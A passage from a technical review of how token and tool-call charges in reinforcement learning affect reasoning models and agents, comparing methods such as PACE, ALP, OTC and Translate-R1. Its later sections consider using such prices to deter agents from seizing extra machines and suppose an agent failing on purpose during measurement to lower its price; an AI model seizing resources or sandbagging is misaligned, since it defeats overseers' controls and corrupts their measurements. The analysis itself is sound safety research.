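The difficulty-based price matters, since removing it lowers the MATH500 score by 12.9 points. But a model trained with that price and no supplied openings is still less accurate than the original on all three sets. PACE's advantage over Efficient-R therefore can't come from the price alone.

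### A second account of the damage

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, arrived at a similar diagnosis with a penalty that charges only correct answers. They agree that a fixed price suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and is too lenient on easy ones. They also identify a distortion that they call dilution of the length baseline. Wrong answers score 0 and contribute nothing to the average charge in the group. If *n* of *G* answers are correct, with an average length of *L*ₐᵥ, the advantage of a correct answer before division by the standard deviation is

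(1 − *n*/*G*) − *λ*(*L* − (*n*/*G*)*L*ₐᵥ)

If 2 of 8 answers are correct and those two average 4,000 tokens, training compares a correct 4,000-token answer with a baseline of 1,000 tokens. It then penalizes the answer for the extra 3,000 tokens, even though the answer is only as long as the average correct one.

For a correct answer of average length, the expression simplifies to (1 − *n*/*G*)(1 − *λL*ₐᵥ), which is positive whenever *λ* is below 1/*L*ₐᵥ. Dilution weakens the incentive to answer correctly, but reverses it only if *λ* exceeds PACE's bound.

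Peng and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems, and accuracy fell most on the easiest test set. With a linear length penalty, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.2% to 76.1%, while its answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 21.9% to 23.3%, but reinforcement learning without a length penalty reached 25.0%, although that run used a different training algorithm. The second model, DeepScaleR, lost accuracy on both tests, falling from 86.9% to 77.2% on GSM8K and from 31.1% to 27.5% on the AIME.

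Another of their tests isolates the effect of the price better than PACE's test does. After correcting the dilution, they compared a fixed penalty with one that weakens as the solve rate falls. On MATH500 the two scored almost the same, at 86.3% and 86.2%. On the 2025 AIME the fixed penalty reached only 21.9%, the same as the untrained model, while the variable penalty reached 26.5%.

### Small charges and hard problems

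Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *CODA* that losses were concentrated on hard problems, as the theory predicts. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems. Their uniform baseline is again Arora and Zanette's method, but at a low setting that deducts at most 10% of the reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so giving up never earns more reward than answering correctly.

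Even so, accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 3.7, 4.2 and 2.9 points lower on the three models than with GRPO without a length penalty, while GSM8K accuracy barely changed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average GSM8K answer shortened from 825 tokens to 391, and accuracy stayed at 92.5%. Its average answer on the 2024 AIME shortened from 8,077 tokens to 7,327, and accuracy fell from 29.6% to 25.4%.

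Wu and colleagues explain such losses through marginal gains. Adding tokens is worthwhile only while the increase in the chance of a correct answer covers their cost, and on hard problems accuracy keeps rising for longer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the extra 750 tokens on the AIME came with 4.2 points of accuracy, or about 0.00006 per token. A price of 0.0001 would exceed that gain, although it is below the 1/*L* bound for an 8,077-token solution. The estimate of the gain is rough because the figures come from two separately trained models. Still, it suggests that a price can reduce accuracy well before whole solutions become unprofitable, as it did with the rough version of the wing simulation.

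The next table shows all three sets of experiments. It compares each uniform penalty with training without one, except in the first row, which uses the original model as the baseline. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Study and model | GSM8K tokens cut | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens cut | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 7B | 62% | −4.3 | 31% | −5.3 |
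| Peng and colleagues, DeepSeek 1.5B | 78% | −9.0 | 9% | −1.7 |
| Peng and colleagues, DeepScaleR 1.5B | 84% | −10.0 | 19% | −3.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, 4B | 44% | +0.4 | 33% | −2.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | 53% | 0.0 | 15% | −1.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, 14B | 56% | −0.3 | 9% | −2.5 |

On GSM8K, models could use about half as many tokens without becoming less accurate, and accuracy fell only with deeper cuts. On the AIME, every model became less accurate, even when the cut was only 9%. Each AIME difference is small, since one problem in the 30-problem set is worth 3.3 points, but all six are in the same direction.

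The training method may explain why GSM8K accuracy held up for Wu and colleagues. They subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so a small charge stays small even when every answer is correct. Peng and colleagues used standard GRPO, which does divide by it, for their penalized runs.

### Collapse at a price below the bound

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a penalty on raw length. It trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps and subtracted 0.3 × *L*/8,192 from the score of every answer, right or wrong, where *L* is the answer's length in tokens. That is about 0.000037 per token, less than a third of the 1/*L* bound for the longest answer allowed in training, so every correct answer earned at least 0.7.

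After 400 steps of training with a length penalty, token use on MATH500 had fallen by 41%, while accuracy had slipped only from 88.8% to 86.8% and accuracy on the 2025 AIME was still 30.0%. By step 1,200, the average MATH500 answer had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 561, and accuracy had dropped to 68.0% on MATH500 and to zero on the AIME. A run without a length penalty kept its accuracy on both.

Part of the explanation may be that the charge also applied to failed attempts. The charge for an 8,192-token attempt is 0.3, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 30%. Lee and colleagues blame GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one gets the highest advantage, and over many steps this pushes the model towards saying almost nothing.

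The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Every variant that combined a bonus for short correct answers with a small length term on wrong ones collapsed, even when the length term had a weight of only 0.01. However, the printed formula for these variants penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the reverse of what the explanation requires. One of two runs with no length term on wrong answers also collapsed, to 59.6% accuracy, while the other finished at 84.4%. With so few runs, chance could account for some of the differences.

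### Uniform penalties that did no harm

Several experiments found that penalizing length did little or no harm to accuracy. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), adding a length penalty shortened answers to MATH500 more than reinforcement learning alone did, and preserved accuracy. Training limited answers to 4,096 tokens, and the result doesn't cover harder problems such as the AIME. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a linear length penalty of up to 0.5 made Qwen 2.5 7B more accurate and more concise on Flawed Fictions, a yes-or-no task about stories. The paper suggests that such a penalty may be harder to balance in long-form writing.

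The same method can help one model and hurt another. Ling and colleagues applied Arora and Zanette's penalty to the two DeepSeek models, training only on GSM8K problems. The smaller model improved on all three test sets, including a rise from 27.7% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME. The larger one got worse on all three, and its AIME accuracy fell from 54.7% to 48.7%. Each model was compared with itself before this training, so the smaller model's gains may come from the reinforcement learning and not from the penalty. Doubling the penalty coefficient from 0.2 to 0.4 sharply reduced the smaller model's token use and accuracy on the harder sets.

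The strongest evidence that length control can be harmless comes from Nvidia's *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which gave zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers became 69% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose on all five test sets. On the 2024 AIME, it used 3,230 tokens instead of 13,241 and scored 55.6% instead of 55.4%.

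Liu and colleagues attribute earlier failures to poor training methods. At first, the model produced no correct answer within the limit for nearly half of the problems, so it learned mainly from easy ones. They dropped problems on which every answer in the group received the same reward. They also loosened a restriction on how much a single update can raise the probability of rare words such as "Wait", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Finally, they divided by the standard deviation across the whole batch instead of within each group. With that last change, the size of a per-token price would also matter when all the answers in a group are correct, because *λ* would no longer cancel.

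This is only partial evidence about prices, because the rule is a cap and tokens below the limit are free. When Liu and colleagues tried other length penalties with the same training method, shortening answers always reduced accuracy somewhat. On the stronger Nemotron-8B, even the cap reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 66.4% to 63.5%, while shortening answers by about 55%. They blame the drop in accuracy on the quality of the public training data.

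These results also complicate the 1/*L* bound, because *L* depends on what the model has learned. At the start of training, when *L* is 13,241 tokens, a correct AIME solution breaks even at a price of about 0.00008 per token. By the end, when *L* is 3,230, it breaks even at about 0.0003. A price of 0.0002 would therefore be too high at the start of training but not at the end.

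## What happens when AI agents are charged for tool calls

A charge for tokens usually shortens a model's reasoning gradually, but a charge for tool calls can make an agent lose a whole ability. A model that can't read a question in Hausa must either call a translator or guess. *Translate-R1* trained a model to make this choice under several kinds of charge. Some charges led it to guess, even though the calls were worth more than they cost.

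### How Translate-R1 charged for translation

The model was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. It worked in 22 languages, grouped by their approximate number of digital speakers. Six were high-resource languages such as English and Japanese, twelve were low-resource languages such as Hausa and Zulu, and four, including Bambara and Twi, had even fewer speakers. The tasks included mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For each task, the model could answer directly or send text up to twice to a 122-billion-parameter model for translation.

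The training program sampled eight attempts at each question and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. All the runs with the translator started from the same model, used the same data and settings, and differed only in scoring.

In the free condition, calls did not affect the reward. The flat charge subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each call, whether or not the answer was correct.

The third condition used OTC, a method that Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, designed to reduce unnecessary tool calls. It gives wrong answers nothing and multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor depends on *m*, the number of calls in the attempt, and *n*, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question. If *n* is at least 1, the factor is

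sin(π*m*/(*m* + *n*))

When the best correct attempt used one call, a correct answer earns 1 with one call and 0.87 with two. If some attempt succeeded without any calls, *n* is 0 and a different formula applies. With a limit of two calls, a correct answer then earns 1, 0.71 or 0.5 for zero, one or two calls. A single correct guess can therefore lower the reward for every attempt that used the translator. (*Translate-R1* set the strength of all its charges to 0.1, so its version of OTC may have been milder.)

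A fourth condition, the group-relative charge, also compared only correct attempts. It slightly raised the reward for attempts with fewer calls than average and lowered it for those with more. *Translate-R1*'s own method adds a confidence gate, which applies this charge only if at least six of the eight attempts were correct without the translator. Meeting that threshold is evidence that the model can answer the question unaided.

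### Large losses in low-resource languages

The table gives the average reward out of 100. For the multiple-choice questions, this is the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and languages | Untrained | Free | Flat | OTC | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, high-resource | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| Multiple choice, low-resource | 49.3 | 76.0 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 74.5 |
| Mathematics, high-resource | 64.3 | 64.3 | 65.7 | 66.0 | 65.3 |
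| Mathematics, low-resource | 30.1 | 62.8 | 51.5 | 42.2 | 61.2 |

In high-resource languages, the flat charge and OTC eliminated almost all the calls with no meaningful loss of accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, the free model used 77.2% of its allowed calls and the flat-charged model used 0.3%, yet their scores were almost the same. In low-resource languages, the same charges eliminated all the benefit of the translator on multiple-choice questions and much of it in mathematics. The gated model kept nearly all of the benefit and made fewer calls than the free model.

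On low-resource multiple-choice questions, the flat-charged model used 1.4% of its allowed calls, the same share as the untrained model, while the free model used 66.2%. The charge therefore seems to have kept the model from learning to use the translator, rather than reducing its existing use. *Translate-R1* reports that a version trained without any translator scored 54.0 on these questions, compared with 48.7 for the flat-charged model.

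The pattern also held in nine languages that were not in the training data, and on Global MMLU, a set of knowledge questions that other researchers built. In the languages where the untrained model did worst on Global MMLU, the free model scored 66.7, the gated model 61.5, and the flat and OTC models 41.9 and 41.2. *Translate-R1* repeated the free and gated runs on an 8-billion-parameter model and got similar results. It did not repeat the flat and OTC runs, so the evidence that those two fail comes only from the smaller model.

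### The feedback loop

*Translate-R1* attributes the failure to lucky guesses. When the model can't understand a question, an attempt without the translator is still sometimes correct, and it then scores higher than the attempts that translated the question first. Training makes guessing more likely as a result, so the next groups of attempts contain more guesses, some of them correct, and fewer translations.

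If one of eight attempts uses the translator and the other seven guess among four options, there is an 87% chance that at least one guess is correct, so a charge that applies whenever an unaided attempt succeeds will usually penalize the translation. The gate allows the charge only if at least six of the seven guesses are correct, which happens about 0.1% of the time. In a language the model understands well enough to answer correctly 80% of the time without help, the gate allows the charge in 58% of groups.

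If lucky guesses drive the loop, tool use should decline less on tasks where guessing rarely works, and this happened under OTC. In low-resource languages, the model used 1.5% of its allowed calls on multiple-choice questions, 22.8% in mathematics and 82.8% when summarizing articles. The group-relative charge without the gate produced a similar pattern, at 2.2%, 26.8% and 61.0%.

The effect of the flat charge is harder to explain this way, because the charge applies to every call whether or not another attempt succeeds by luck. Lucky guesses raise the average reward for guessing, but a model that compared average rewards would still translate if translation added more reward than the charge took away.

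### Comparing the charge with the break-even price

Translation calls added more to the reward than the charge would have taken away. *Translate-R1* limits the model to two calls per question, so the free model, which used 66.2% of that allowance on low-resource multiple-choice questions, made about 1.32 calls per question. At 0.1 per call, the charge would have reduced its reward by about 13 points out of 100, to 62.8. The flat-charged model made almost no calls and had a net reward of 48.4, so it would have earned more under its own scoring rule by behaving like the free model.

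The gated model would have earned an even higher net reward, 65.0. It had the same starting point and training data, so the model could have learned such a policy.

The next table applies the flat charge to all three policies. The last column gives the break-even price of the gated model's extra calls, which is its gain in reward over the flat-charged model divided by the number of extra calls. These figures are calculated from *Translate-R1*'s averages, and a policy that chose well question by question could do better.

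| Task and languages | Free, net | Flat, net | Gated, net | Break-even price per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, low-resource | 62.8 | 48.4 | 65.0 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice, fewest speakers | 53.4 | 54.4 | 55.1 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics, low-resource | 44.3 | 45.9 | 50.1 | 0.17 |
| Summaries, low-resource | −5.0 | 7.0 | −5.6 | 0.02 |

The gap between the price of the extra calls and their value was widest on low-resource multiple-choice questions, where the price was just over a third of the value. In mathematics, the free model usually called twice, which was not worth the price, but the gated model's more selective calls would still have been. For the languages with the fewest speakers, the price was close to the calls' value, so little net reward was lost when training eliminated them.

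The flat charge gave the better result on summaries by its own measure, because the gated model made about 1.5 more calls per article and gained only 2.5 points. The gate checks only whether the model can manage without the tool, so it can protect calls whose help isn't worth the charge.

*Translate-R1* also varied the strength of the ungated penalties from 0.05 to 0.3, and every setting led to the same low level of tool use. On low-resource multiple-choice questions, a price of 0.05 is far below the break-even price and 0.3 is slightly above it. A policy that maximized net reward would therefore translate at 0.05 and stop at 0.3, but the trained policy stopped at both. Calculating which calls still increase net reward therefore does not predict which calls an agent will make after training.

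### Why the size of the charge may not matter

One possible reason is the way training compares attempts. GRPO, the method behind most of the token experiments, usually divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that this gives every group roughly the same variance. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states that with only two attempts, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their scores.

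In one group of eight attempts, every answer is correct, and four of the attempts made one tool call each while the others made none. At a price of 0.1 per call, the attempts that made a call score 0.9 and the others score 1. Subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 for calling and +1 for not calling. In a second group, the four attempts that made one call to translate are correct, and the four that guessed are wrong. They score 0.9 and 0, so the advantages are +1 for calling and −1 for guessing.

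The two groups push the model equally hard in opposite directions, even though the calls raised net reward by 3.6 in the second group and lowered it by only 0.4 in the first. After division, only how often each kind of group occurs matters, and raising the price from 0.05 to 0.3 changes none of these advantages. This would explain why the strength of the penalty made no difference, but *Translate-R1* doesn't say whether it divides by the standard deviation, so this is a conjecture.

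OTC may have another problem, because each attempt's reward depends on the other attempts in its group. Gao and colleagues prove that, with such rewards, subtracting the group's average changes what training optimizes. In a group of *K* attempts, each attempt gets credit for its own reward minus 1/(*K* − 1) times its effect on the other attempts' rewards. A correct guess made without tool calls lowers the OTC reward of the attempts that used the tool, so it gets extra credit for that reduction. Gao and colleagues tested this on rewards for diverse answers, not on tool charges.

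### When the agent rarely tries the tool

A model can also learn only from calls that it makes. If it starts by using 1.4% of its allowed calls, spread evenly over questions, between 80% and 90% of groups of eight contain no call. Rarity alone didn't prevent learning, since the model with free calls began at the same level and soon learned to translate. The model under the flat charge started with equally few calls, and the charge reduced the reward for each one.

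Early attempts with a tool may also fail. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) examined groups of attempts in which a model used a tool in some and not in others. Every attempt with the tool was wrong in about 40% of these groups, while every attempt without it was wrong in about 25%. A charge further penalizes tool use in groups where the model hasn't yet learned to use the tool well.

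Agents sometimes abandon tools even when calls are free. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about videos, tool use fell from 2.5 calls per attempt to zero within seven training steps of ordinary GRPO. So when an agent stops using a tool that it is charged for, the charge may not be the cause. *Translate-R1* addresses this problem by including a comparison in which the same model can call the tool for free.

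Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that strong penalties early in training discourage exploration, so a model learns to avoid tools before it can find out when they help. They did not test this directly, since OTC is not among the methods they compared. They propose a remedy called EAPO.

For each question, EAPO samples 16 attempts and disables the tools in at least two of them. This gives the training program direct evidence of whether the model can answer unaided. The charge then depends on difficulty, *d*, which is the share of the attempts that are wrong. The original reward is multiplied by

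*d* + (1 − *d*)e^(−*β*(*c* − *c*ₘᵢₙ))

where *c* is the number of calls in the attempt, *c*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and *β* sets the strength of the charge. Attempts without calls are never charged.

Suppose *β* is 1 and 12 of the 16 attempts are correct. One call more than the minimum reduces the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.53. If only 2 of the 16 are correct, the same extra call reduces it to 0.92. A lucky guess on a hard question can still set the minimum to zero, but the resulting charge is small. Most attempts fail at the start of training, so the charge is also weak when the model most needs to explore.

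Chen and colleagues trained three models with access to Wikipedia search and a Python interpreter. Compared with GRPO without a charge, EAPO, which charges for tool calls, improved average performance on nine sets of mathematics and knowledge questions by 7% to 10% in relative terms and reduced calls by 18% to 25%. The gain is not due to the charge alone, because EAPO also gives extra weight to certain tokens. When Chen and colleagues removed only the charge, calls on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, rose from 1.99 to 3.49. The extra calls evidently did little good, since the score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 54.1 to 51.2.

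They also varied *β*. Moderate charges helped and very strong ones reduced accuracy, but all settings performed about equally for roughly the first 25 steps. This early similarity is what the formula should produce when most answers are still wrong, and it is the closest their experiments come to testing the claim about early penalties.

Before any reinforcement learning, EAPO trains the model on 10,000 worked examples. Skipping this stage hurt performance the most, reducing the HotpotQA score to 32.7. Tool use hardly changed, at 2.03 calls, so the examples seem to have taught the model to use its tools well, not just more often.

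### Other experiments that vary the charge

Charges don't always cause such losses. In Wang and colleagues' original tests of OTC, a 7-billion-parameter model made 68.3% fewer searches on one set of factual questions, and its accuracy fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%. With a 3-billion-parameter model and the same training method, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a 14.2% drop in accuracy under OTC for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This matches a fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in Wang and colleagues' results on a 30-problem mathematics competition, a difference of only one problem.

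Wang and colleagues also tried adding the tool reward to the correctness reward instead of multiplying the two. The model then raised its reward by making fewer calls, even when its answers were wrong. A flat charge is also additive, so a model could exploit it in the same way.

*CARE-PO* retrained agents of three sizes with OTC and found that the method's effect can depend on model size. The agent with 27 billion parameters collapsed to 0.01 tool calls per attempt after step 300, while those with 4 and 9 billion did not collapse. Before the collapse, the largest agent had solved 52.1% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require tools, with an average of 5.57 calls.

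*CARE-PO*'s own method varies the price within a single training run and scales it to the expected needs of each task. A tag in the prompt asks for low or high effort, and the price of a call is 2.25 times as high under the low-effort tag as under the high-effort one. The higher price reduced calls at every size but had an inconsistent effect on success.

| Model size | Success, higher price | Calls, higher price | Success, lower price | Calls, lower price |
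|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 31.9% | 5.01 | 31.9% | 7.60 |
| 9 billion | 39.8% | 3.42 | 43.8% | 4.44 |
| 27 billion | 57.4% | 5.20 | 54.7% | 6.12 |

The price is not the only difference between the two settings, since the high-effort tag also gives more credit for partial progress.

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, describe a dilemma for any reward that combines correctness and tool use. A strong penalty on tool use suppresses calls the agent needs, while a weak one is negligible beside the larger reward differences between right and wrong answers. This second problem arises only in groups with both right and wrong answers, because GRPO makes even a tiny penalty count when every answer is right.

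Yan and colleagues' method calculates separate advantages for correctness and tool use, and compares tool use only among correct attempts. They tried weights of 0 (no charge), 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for the tool component. On CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, accuracy was 51.0%, 52.7%, 54.1% and 51.5% respectively. A weight of 0.15 was best or tied for best on all five test sets, and even 0.20 beat no charge on four of them. They don't report the number of calls at each weight, so it is unclear whether the strongest charge removed useful calls or harmed training in some other way.

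Sometimes an agent is right to stop using a tool that it is charged for. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, trained an agent that could zoom in on a video, recall earlier scenes or wait for new ones. They observe that a few blurry frames are often enough to guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, so a charge for tools can make guessing earn more reward than using them. To counter this, they remove detail or history from some of the videos, so that the tools matter more often, and reward a call when the evidence it returns makes the correct answer more likely.

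### Lost work without a measure of deterred acquisition

None of these agent experiments measures both the useful work a charge prevents and the acquisition it deters. *CARE-PO* comes closest, because it used an automated judge to classify the calls that its 9-billion-parameter agent stopped making under the higher price. The judge found that 58% of these calls repeated earlier ones, 20% brought no new information and 21% were necessary. The agent made 4.84 fewer calls per task than the untrained model, so it lost about one necessary call per task. Its success rate hardly changed, perhaps because it also got stuck less often. The share of attempts that reached the 20-call limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4%.

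Searching wastefully is different from acquiring resources, though. Metoyer's tampering experiment recorded both task success and whether button presses were deterred, but the button had no legitimate use. A direct test would give agents large legitimate jobs and a chance to seize extra machines, then record at several prices whether they complete the jobs and whether they seize the machines.

Such a test would also have to establish why an agent left the machines alone. The translation model trained with a flat charge avoided a tool whose benefit would have exceeded the charge, apparently because training never taught it how useful the tool was. An agent could ignore spare machines for the same reason, even if the charge were too low to deter it once it learned how useful they were.

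## Setting the price by the needs of the task

A flat price harms large tasks. One remedy is a task-dependent price, which is lower for tasks that need many units. To set it, the developer has to find out how many units each task needs. Most published methods infer this from how often the model succeeds. Others query a second model about each tool call, or measure how much effort people put into the same task.

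### Pricing by solve rate

The group of answers that GRPO samples for each problem also yields a solve rate, the share that are correct, at no extra cost. PACE multiplies its length penalty by a factor that depends on this rate, *ρ*:

*α*(*ρ*) = 1 − cos(π*ρ*/2)

Feng and colleagues apply the factor to normalized length, so the longest answer in a group loses the full *α*(*ρ*) and the shortest loses nothing. For an easy problem with a solve rate of 0.9, the factor is about 0.84, so the longest answer loses most of the reward for being correct. For a hard problem with a solve rate of 0.1, the factor is 0.012, so the longest answer loses about 1% of that reward.

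A uniform normalized penalty gives the model an incentive to give up on problems it often fails. PACE's schedule also removes this incentive. Its curve lies below the line *α* = *ρ* at every solve rate between 0 and 1, so even an attempt of the maximum length earns more on average than a quick wrong answer.

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, use a straight line with a floor. Their Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) scores an answer of *L* tokens as

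*R* = *C* − *βL* × max(*ρ*, 1/*K*)

where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *K* is the number of sampled answers, and *β* sets the strength of the charge. (They use one symbol for both the answer's length and a normalizing constant. This version reads it as the length.) Because of the floor, the model still pays a little on problems it never solves.

A price proportional to the solve rate removes the extra burden that a flat price puts on risky tasks, but it gives no relief to a task that is merely large. A task worth *v* that needs *n* units and succeeds with probability *ρ* earns *ρv* on average and costs *βρn*, where *β* is the constant of proportionality. The solve rate cancels, so the task is worthwhile when *β* is below *v*/*n*.

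Xiang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR and tested it with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. On MATH500, its answers shrank from 2,326 tokens to 646, and accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, answers shrank from 3,906 tokens to 2,254, and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. The AIME result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the original model's answers were close to the limit and many must have reached it.

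The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training. But a model trained with Arora and Zanette's uniform penalty used 4.57 times as many, so most of this shift may not require a solve-rate price. The comparison is loose because the models had different training histories.

There is another reason to doubt that the varying price made answers to easy problems shorter. Xiang and colleagues set *β* to 0.0000001, so a 10,000-token answer to a problem the model always solves loses only 0.001. A penalty that small matters mainly in groups where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, and there GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation cancels both *β* and the solve rate. If Xiang and colleagues kept that division, which they don't specify, easy problems would still get shorter answers simply because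 they produce more groups with no mistakes. Their test of a smaller *β* fits this explanation. When they cut *β* to a tenth in another model, the average AIME answer grew only from 2,740 tokens to 2,993, and the average MATH500 answer from 679 to 1,063.

### A direct comparison with a fixed charge

*Apriel-Reasoner* offers cleaner evidence. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, instruction-following and function calls. The first 14,000 tokens of an answer were free. Beyond that, up to the limit of 16,000, an answer of *L* tokens lost

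*m*(*L* − 14,000)/2,000

*m* was the solve rate for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong or unfinished one. A second model had the same starting point, data and training method, but its *m* was always 1.

| Test | Accuracy, fixed charge | Tokens, fixed charge | Accuracy, solve-rate charge | Tokens, solve-rate charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 11,100 | 78.3% | 11,300 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.9% | 4,500 | 69.8% | 5,800 |
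| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 75.6% | 1,500 | 77.3% | 1,900 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.7% | 7,000 | 70.8% | 7,400 |

The solve-rate charge gave higher accuracy than the fixed charge on all four tests and used modestly more tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 73.3% on the AIME with 16,600 tokens. Training with the fixed charge slightly lowered that score, while training with the solve-rate charge raised it.

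Pardinas and colleagues also looked at the six AIME problems that the fixed-charge model solved less than a quarter of the time. Accuracy on these rose from 10% to 22% with the new model. Choosing problems on which the fixed-charge model did badly favours the new one, so chance may account for part of the gain. Wrong attempts on these problems also got longer, from 22,810 tokens to 27,590, with a limit of 32,000.

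The formula reduces the charge by less than it seems to, because most attempts at a hard problem fail and failed attempts incur the full charge. A 15,000-token attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50% under the fixed charge, or above 38% under the solve-rate charge.

### Weak deterrence on hard tasks

These methods protect work on hard tasks by lowering the price of resources when the model usually fails. If a developer used the same schedule to deter acquisition, the price would be lowest where an agent might have the most to gain from acquiring resources.

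Suppose the developer applies PACE's schedule to machines that an agent takes, and applies the full factor to the attempt in which the agent takes the most. If success earns a reward of 1, extra machines can add at most 1 − *ρ* to the expected reward.

| Solve rate | Charge for taking the most machines | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
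| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.1 |

The charge is certain to exceed the gain only when the solve rate is above about 0.6. At a solve rate of 0.1, the gain from machines that raise the chance of success by just two percentage points exceeds the charge.

The price does rise if acquisition works, because the solve rate then goes up. This correction comes late. Take a task that the agent completes 10% of the time with its own machines and 90% of the time with seized ones, a gain of 0.8. As seizures spread during training, the charge climbs, and it reaches 0.8 when the overall solve rate is 0.87. By then, about 96% of attempts involve a seizure. (This treats every seizure as the same size and ignores variation between groups.)

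PACE's normalization weakens deterrence further. The charge depends on how an attempt compares with others in its group, so it is no higher for taking 4,000 machines than for taking 40 if each is the largest number taken in its group. If all the attempts in a group take the same number, there is no charge.

ALP charges for the actual quantity, which avoids that problem, but its minimum price is low. In the earlier three-plan example, deterring the seizure of 40 units required a price above 0.8 per unit. With 16 samples, the price on a task the agent never completes is a sixteenth of the full price, so the full price would have to exceed 12.8. The agent would face that full price on a bug fix it always completes, even though the fix breaks even at a price of 5.

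### Difficulty, need and failure

Feng and colleagues justify their schedule by assuming that easier problems generally need less reasoning. This is reasonable for school and competition mathematics, but elsewhere a task's difficulty doesn't always predict the resources it needs. For example, converting a million files to a new format is easy but takes a lot of computing, and a hard riddle can have a one-line solution.

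An agent might complete both the wing simulation and the spreadsheet check nearly every time. ALP's formula would then produce a flat price again, charging the same per hour for both even though the simulation needs five thousand hours and the check needs one. PACE would suit the simulation better because it charges only for differences between attempts, and every attempt would need the five thousand hours.

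Impossible tasks cause a different problem. When every attempt fails, PACE's factor is zero, so the agent can use any amount of resources without penalty. Training neither reinforces nor discourages this use, because all the attempts score the same. Pardinas and colleagues' full charge for wrong answers does discourage it, but also discourages long attempts at problems that are hard but solvable. The solve rate doesn't show which treatment is right, because it is zero both for impossible problems and for those the model has yet to solve.

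An agent could also try to lower its price by failing on purpose. In a group of eight correct answers, one deliberate failure would reduce PACE's factor from 1 to 0.80. The failed attempt would lose a reward of 1, while the other seven would save at most 0.2 each. Training scores each attempt separately, so the failed one gets no credit for those savings. Subtracting the group average actually counts the savings against the failed attempt, according to Gao and colleagues' result on rewards that depend on the group.

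The risk is greater if the developer measures the solve rate once, before training, and fixes the price from it. A model that underperformed during the measurement would then face a lower price throughout training. The model would have to anticipate how the developer would use the result, and none of these experiments tests for that.

### Asking a judge about each call

A second model can assess whether a particular use of a resource was necessary. This comes closer to what a flat price lacks, which is any information about purpose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, applied it to an agent with a 7-billion-parameter model, a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The reward was

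*R* = *C* − 0.5*u*

where *u* is the number of calls that the judge, GPT-5 Nano, considered unnecessary. Necessary calls were free. Two unnecessary calls cancelled the reward for a correct answer.

In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, an agent learned during training to associate an irrelevant tag with searching. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems. Only the factual questions carried a tag, such as a made-up web index number. When the index tag appeared on grade-school mathematics problems, the agent's search rate was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% without the tag. With the judge's charge in training, the search rate was 0.2% with or without the tag, and accuracy on tagged problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. On harder mathematics problems, the charge reduced the search rate on tagged problems from 22.6% to zero.

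Yang and colleagues report the charged agents' results only on mathematics, where searching is useless and a flat charge of 0.5 per call might have done as well. They don't report whether the agents still searched when a factual question required it, which is the test that matters for useful work. Each condition also had only one training run, of 30 steps.

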